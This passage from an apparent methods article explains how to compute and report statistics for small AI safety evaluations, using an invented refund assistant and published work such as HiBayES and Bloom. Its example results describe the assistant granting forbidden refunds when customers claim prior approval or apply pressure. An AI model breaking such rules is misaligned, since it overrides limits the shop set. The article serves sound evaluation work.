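| 0 of 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% | 0% to 52% | 0.4% to 46% |
| 1 of 5 | −15% to 55% | 4% to 62% | 0.5% to 72% | 4% to 64% |
| 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% | 15% to 95% | 22% to 88% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% | 0.2% to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 0.3% to 45% | 2% to 41% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |

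All three methods give very wide intervals. After five runs, 1 violation and 3 violations are compatible with many of the same probabilities.

### How often the intervals are right

In *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods in simulations where they knew the true success probability. They drew 100 probabilities at random, with every value equally likely, and simulated 200 tests for each one at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true probability.

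With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is much larger in small tests. Under the same assumptions, an exact calculation gives about 77% for ten questions and 50% for three. With three questions, two of the four possible results produce an interval of zero width. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the observed results, also did badly. If all five runs passed, every resample consists of five passes, so the interval again has zero width.

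The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to 95% coverage at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either, and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary.

The Bayesian method had an advantage in the main simulation because the true probabilities came from the same uniform distribution that its prior assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the probabilities from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were often too wide, though they generally still did at least as well as those from the usual formula. In tests of rule-breaking, many violation probabilities may also be close to zero. After 0 violations in 5 runs, the Bayesian interval in the table starts at 0.4%, so it excludes the true probability if the assistant never breaks the rule.

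The 95% Wilson interval can also contain the true violation probability much less than 95% of the time. If a scenario's true probability is 3.6%, about 17% of five-run tests will have at least one violation. The Wilson interval after one violation starts at 3.62%, just above the true value, so the interval contains the true value in only 83% of tests. A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains it at least 95% of the time, whatever the true probability. For a single safety scenario with a handful of runs, that guarantee justifies the wider interval.

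Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results, based on simulations of tests with 15 to 100 items. He strongly advises against the bootstrap at these sizes. His software package, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This cutoff is a sensible default for a tool that has to handle many kinds of data, but a tester with five runs can still report the count and an exact interval.

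### After no violations

The result most likely to mislead is a row of passes. A tester who only wants to know how high the violation probability could be can use a one-sided 95% upper limit, which is the probability at which *n* passes in a row would have a 5% chance:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all passes | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
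| 20 | 14% |

A scenario in which the assistant pays out 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all five runs, so 45% is the one-sided upper limit after five passes. This is lower than the 52% in the earlier table because the whole 5% risk of error is on one side. A tester should decide to use a one-sided limit before seeing the results.

If all 20 scenarios pass all five runs, the suite has 100 passes and the upper limit on its violation rate is 3%. This limit applies to the average over the 20 scenarios, so the tester can report that the rate is below 3% on average, but not that it is below 3% in every scenario.

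### Safe and dangerous scenarios that chance creates

A table of results by scenario invites readers to look for the best and worst rows. Suppose again that the refund assistant has a violation probability of 0.20 in each of 20 scenarios, and the team runs each one five times. On average, the table will look like this:

| Violations in five runs | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
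| 3 or more | 1.2 |

Six or seven of the 20 scenarios appear safe, and there is a 70% chance that at least one will have three or more violations, an apparent rate of at least 60%, even though all 20 have the same true rate. If the team reruns that scenario after an edit that has no effect, it will have two or fewer violations 94% of the time, so the edit would again look like a fix.

To check whether the scenarios differ by more than chance, a tester can compare the scatter of the counts with what equal probabilities would produce. With *xᵢ* violations in scenario *i*, *n* runs of each scenario and a suite rate *r*, calculate

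sum of (*xᵢ* − *nr*)² / ( *nr*(1 − *r*) )

For 20 equally risky scenarios, this value averages about 19 and exceeds 30 only about 5% of the time. A value above 30 is evidence that at least some scenarios differ, but a lower value doesn't prove that they are all alike, since five runs per scenario can easily miss moderate differences.

### Comparing two assistants on one scenario

Suppose the old assistant breaks the rule in 3 of 5 runs of the grinder scenario and the new one in 0 of 5. Fisher's exact test holds the total fixed at three violations in ten runs and calculates how often chance alone would divide them this unevenly. There are 120 ways to choose which three of the ten runs contain the violations, and in 10 of them all three belong to the old assistant, a probability of 8.3%. The opposite split is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.17, well above the usual threshold of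 0.05.

If one assistant commits a violation in 0 of 5 runs and another in 4 of 5, the p-value is 0.048. With five runs of each assistant, the number of runs with violations must therefore differ by at least four to be significant at the 0.05 level in this test.

If both assistants have a violation probability of 0.20, the test wrongly reports a difference in only about 0.5% of comparisons, rather than 5%. But it often misses even a large difference. If one assistant never breaks the rule and the other breaks it 65% of the time, the test detects the difference in only 43% of comparisons.

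Bowyer and colleagues prefer to draw violation probabilities from each assistant's posterior and count how often one assistant's is higher. If the old assistant commits violations in 3 of 5 runs and the new one in 0 of 5, uniform priors give a 97% chance that the old assistant has the higher violation probability. This sounds much more convincing than a p-value of 0.17, but the 95% Bayesian interval for the difference still just includes zero.

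Neither method protects a team that searches all 20 scenarios for the largest gap. If two identical assistants have a violation probability of 0.20 in every scenario, there is a 54% chance that at least one scenario will show no violations for one assistant and three or more for the other. The 97% applies to a scenario the team chose before seeing the results.

To judge which assistant is better overall, the team should make a single comparison across the suite. When each assistant has one yes-or-no result per scenario, Arawjo recommends Bonett and Price's interval for paired results. In his simulations, it had better worst-case coverage than a Bayesian paired method from Bowyer and colleagues. He has not yet published validation of his methods for repeated runs, so a team with five runs per scenario would do better to calculate the difference in rates for each scenario and base the interval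 on how much those differences vary.

### Pulling scenario rates towards the average

Since part of the spread between scenarios is due to chance, a tester can often get better estimates by moving each rate towards the suite average. This is partial pooling. The Beta prior offers a simple way to do it. A Beta(1,4) prior has a mean of 0.20 and carries as much weight as five runs. After *x* violations in *n* runs, the pooled estimate is

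(1 + *x*) / (5 + *n*)

With five runs, the estimate is halfway between the observed rate and 0.20. A scenario with violations in 0 of 5 runs gets an estimate of 0.10 instead of 0, and one with violations in 3 of 5 gets 0.40 instead of 0.60.

Whether this helps depends on how much the scenarios really differ. The next table shows the typical error of the estimates for the three suites from earlier sections, each with a suite rate of 20%.

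| Violation probabilities of the 20 scenarios | Observed rates | Pooled with Beta(1,4) |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.20 | 17.9 points | 8.9 points |
| Ten at 0 and ten at 0.40 | 15.5 points | 12.6 points |
| Sixteen at 0 and four at 1 | 0 points | 20.0 points |

In the last suite, the observed rates equal the true rates, so pooling makes every estimate wrong. It lowers the estimate from 100% to 60% for the four scenarios in which the assistant always breaks the rule, and raises it from 0% to 10% for the 16 in which it never does.

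A strong prior can hide a dangerous scenario more thoroughly. Suppose the shop's earlier tests suggest that most scenarios have a violation probability near 5%, and the team uses a Beta(1,19) prior, which counts as much as 20 runs. If the assistant then breaks the rule in 5 of 5 runs of a new scenario, the pooled estimate is 6/25, or 24%. At a true probability of 5%, all five runs would be violations in only about three of every ten million sets of five runs. This shows that the scenario doesn't belong with the others, but the formula still pulls its estimate toward theirs.

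Pooling is safest when the team has reason to think the scenarios are similar, as with refund requests that differ only in the product. The report should always show the raw counts beside the pooled estimates, and someone should read the transcripts of any scenario whose violation count would be nearly impossible under the prior.

### HiBayES

A hierarchical model uses the data to set how strongly to pool results across scenarios, so the tester doesn't have to guess. It estimates the average and spread of the scenarios' violation rates, then pools a lot when the rates look alike and little when they clearly differ. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The framework's software works on logs from Inspect, the institute's own testing framework.

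In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning, while the hierarchical model puts the overall figure midway between the two subjects. If the shop ran some scenarios more often than others, pooling the runs would likewise give those scenarios more weight. Averaging the scenario rates instead is enough to solve this.

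In an example closer to the refund test, four models attempted the 165 GAIA tasks, with about ten attempts per task in each set-up. On most tasks, the attempts either all passed or all failed. An ordinary statistical model that gives similar tasks a common success rate fits such data badly, so Luettgau and colleagues use a Beta-Binomial model, in which each task has its own rate drawn from a shared Beta distribution. That distribution can have one peak near 0% and another near 100%, so the model can estimate a rate near 0% for a task that always fails, rather than one close to the average.

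The choice of priors matters more with five runs than in these examples. For differences between subjects, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior with a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds, which are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Around an average of 20%, a spread of 0.1 puts nearly all the rates between 17% and 23%. With thousands of answers, the data outweigh this prior, as the gap between 47% and 84% shows. If the shop used it for scenarios with five runs each, the estimated rate for a scenario with a result of 3 of 5 could be barely above 20%. Luettgau and colleagues use a wider scale of 0.5 for differences between GAIA tasks, and recommend checking before the analysis what results the chosen priors imply.

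One of their rules is unsafe with few runs. They conclude that two models perform equivalently when one model's Bayesian interval lies entirely inside the other's. After 1 violation in 5 runs, the interval in the first table runs from 4% to 64%. After 40 violations in 100 runs, it would run from about 31% to 50%, entirely inside the wider interval. Under this rule, the two assistants would count as equivalent simply because one of them had so few runs. To claim equivalence, a tester should state in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, and show that the interval for the difference excludes anything larger.

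### Counting risky scenarios and choosing where to add runs

A shop may care more about how many scenarios are risky than about the average violation rate. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate this number in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. They calculate a separate Beta posterior for each prompt, find the probability that its rate is above a chosen threshold, and combine these probabilities into a distribution for the number of prompts above the threshold.

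One study tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests that it should refuse. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it refused 98 of them. The study then collected 50 answers to each request with normal randomness. The most likely number of requests with a refusal probability above 95% was 94, so the model was less than 95% reliable on about four requests that it had refused in the first test.

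Ten answers per request were too few for this question. Longjohn and colleagues used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which assumes that most requests have a refusal rate near 0% or 100%. Even if the model had refused every request ten times out of ten, the expected number of requests above the threshold would be only about 70 with that prior, and 43 with a uniform prior. When the answer depends this much on the prior, testers have to report which prior they used.

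Longjohn and colleagues also tried adding runs one at a time. After each answer, their method calculates which prompt's next answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about how many prompts are above the threshold the most. The greedy version uses the current average estimate for each prompt. The other version, Thompson sampling, draws a random value from each prompt's posterior, so it sometimes chooses prompts that look less useful.

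Both adaptive methods helped in a test that counted on how many of 80 prompts GPT-4o mini was preferred to GPT-4.1 nano at least 75% of the time. Their estimates were fairly stable after an average of 35 answers per prompt, while the estimate from dividing answers equally among the prompts was still drifting after 50. In the refusal test, the adaptive methods had no clear advantage. Most requests were refused nearly every time, so there was little to gain from choosing which ones to run more often.

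For the shop, the greedy method can assign the next run to a scenario with no violations, whereas testers usually rerun the failures. Suppose the team wants to know how many scenarios have a violation probability above 10%, and starts with a uniform prior. A scenario with violations in 3 of 5 runs is almost certainly above the threshold. One with no violations in 5 runs has a 53% chance of being above it, so the method would run that scenario next.

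These extra runs, like reruns of failures, should not count toward the suite rate. The team can calculate that rate from the first five runs of each scenario.

### What Bloom's error bars leave out

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Anthropic that writes and runs its own scenarios. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and one language model invents situations that might bring it out. A second model plays the user and makes up any tool results, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The "elicitation rate" is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

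The published results cover four behaviours in 16 models. Each combination of model and behaviour has three suites of 100 conversations, and each suite gives one rate. The error bars show the standard deviation of the three rates. Because the suites can contain different scenarios, the bars include some of the variation that comes from writing a new set, which repeats of a fixed suite would miss.

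A standard deviation measures how much one suite's rate typically differs from another's. A 95% interval for the average of three suites is much wider, extending about 2.5 standard deviations on either side, because three results give so little information about how much the rates vary. Readers who mistake standard deviation bars for 95% intervals will think the rates are far more certain than they are.

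The length of the bars is very uncertain. If the true standard deviation is 4 points, the value calculated from three suites will often be as low as 1 or as high as 7. A short bar may just mean that the three results happened to fall close together. If all three suites have a rate of zero, the bar disappears, even though 0 violations in 300 independent conversations would support an upper limit of about 1%.

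The bars also leave out the effect of anything that stayed the same in all three suites, including the evaluator, which was Claude Opus 4.1 throughout the published comparison. In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios and the judge fixed and changed the model that played the user. One target had hidden instructions to become steadily more cheerful. It scored only about 1 point higher than the normal model when GPT-5 played the user, but about 6 points higher when other models did. Gupta and colleagues advise anyone who quotes a Bloom result to include the full configuration, which is good advice for any test with a simulated user.

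A suite rate with an error bar also gives no information about individual scenarios. When Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each, those with mid-range average scores varied most between runs, while those with very high or low averages hardly varied. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since five scores can average close to 1 only if nearly all of them are 1. Still, a single conversation is least informative for the mid-range scenarios, so reports should give the counts for these.

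### A sample report

The following report on the refund assistant uses invented results. The team ran 20 scenarios five times each and set the level of pressure before every run.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund assistant, model release of 14 August 2026, instructions version 12 |
| Simulator | One model, release of 2 July 2026, temperature 1.0, customer prompt version 3, new persona for every run |
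| Scenarios | 20 late-refund requests, written by the shop's support team |
| Pressure mix | In each scenario, two runs at low pressure, two at medium and one at high |
| Pressure reached | A reader who saw only the customer's messages found that 93 of 100 runs kept to the assigned level; the team kept the other seven in their assigned groups |
| Judge | A program that checks whether a refund went through on the order |
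| Exclusions | Six of 106 runs: the customer began acting as the assistant in four, and the server failed in two. A checker who couldn't see the verdicts applied written rules to every run, and the team replaced each excluded run with a new one |
| Violations | 18 of 100 runs |
| By pressure | Low 2 of 40, medium 7 of 40, high 9 of 20 |
| Reruns after seeing verdicts | None |

A reader can use the counts for each pressure level to calculate a standardised rate for a different mix of conversations. If customers applied low pressure in 50% of conversations, medium in 30% and high in 20%, the rate would be about 17%.

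The next table gives the results by scenario, with Clopper-Pearson intervals and a sentence that each result supports.

| Scenarios | Violations in each | 95% interval for each | Wording that the result permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer says a colleague approved the refund | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% | "The assistant broke the rule every time, at all three levels of pressure." |
| Customer threatens to call her bank | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% | "The assistant broke the rule in three of five runs. We need more runs to say whether this scenario is worse than average." |
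| Two others | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% | "The assistant can break the rule in these scenarios." |
| Six others | 1 of 5 | 0.5% to 72% | "The assistant can break the rule in these scenarios." |
| Ten others | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% | "We saw no violations in five runs. This doesn't rule out a violation probability of 50%." |

One confirmed violation shows that the assistant can break the rule in that scenario, however wide the interval is. There are too few runs to call the ten scenarios without violations "safe" or to rank the rows with one and two violations.

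Chance is unlikely to explain the scenario with violations in 5 of 5 runs. If every scenario had the suite's 18% violation probability, the chance that any of the 20 would fail all five runs would be about 0.4%. The scatter formula gives 43 for the full table, well above 30. Without this scenario, it gives 24 for the other 19, which chance could easily produce. The team can start repairing this fault now, but it should run the bank scenario again before treating that scenario as a special problem.

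Evaluators can report the result for the whole suite this way: "With this simulator and pressure mix, the assistant broke the rule in 18% of runs. The 95% interval is about 12% to 24% for these 20 scenarios, and about 6% to 30% for new scenarios of the same kind." The second interval is calculated from the spread of the 20 scenario rates, and it is only approximate because one scenario accounts for much of that spread.

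If a language model had judged the runs, the report would also need to include the number of verdicts people checked and the errors they found. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests directly on a judge's verdicts, even when the judge agrees well with people. In his simulations, better agreement on yes-or-no verdicts reduced false findings but didn't eliminate them. To correct the results, his package requires a random sample of at least 15 human labels.
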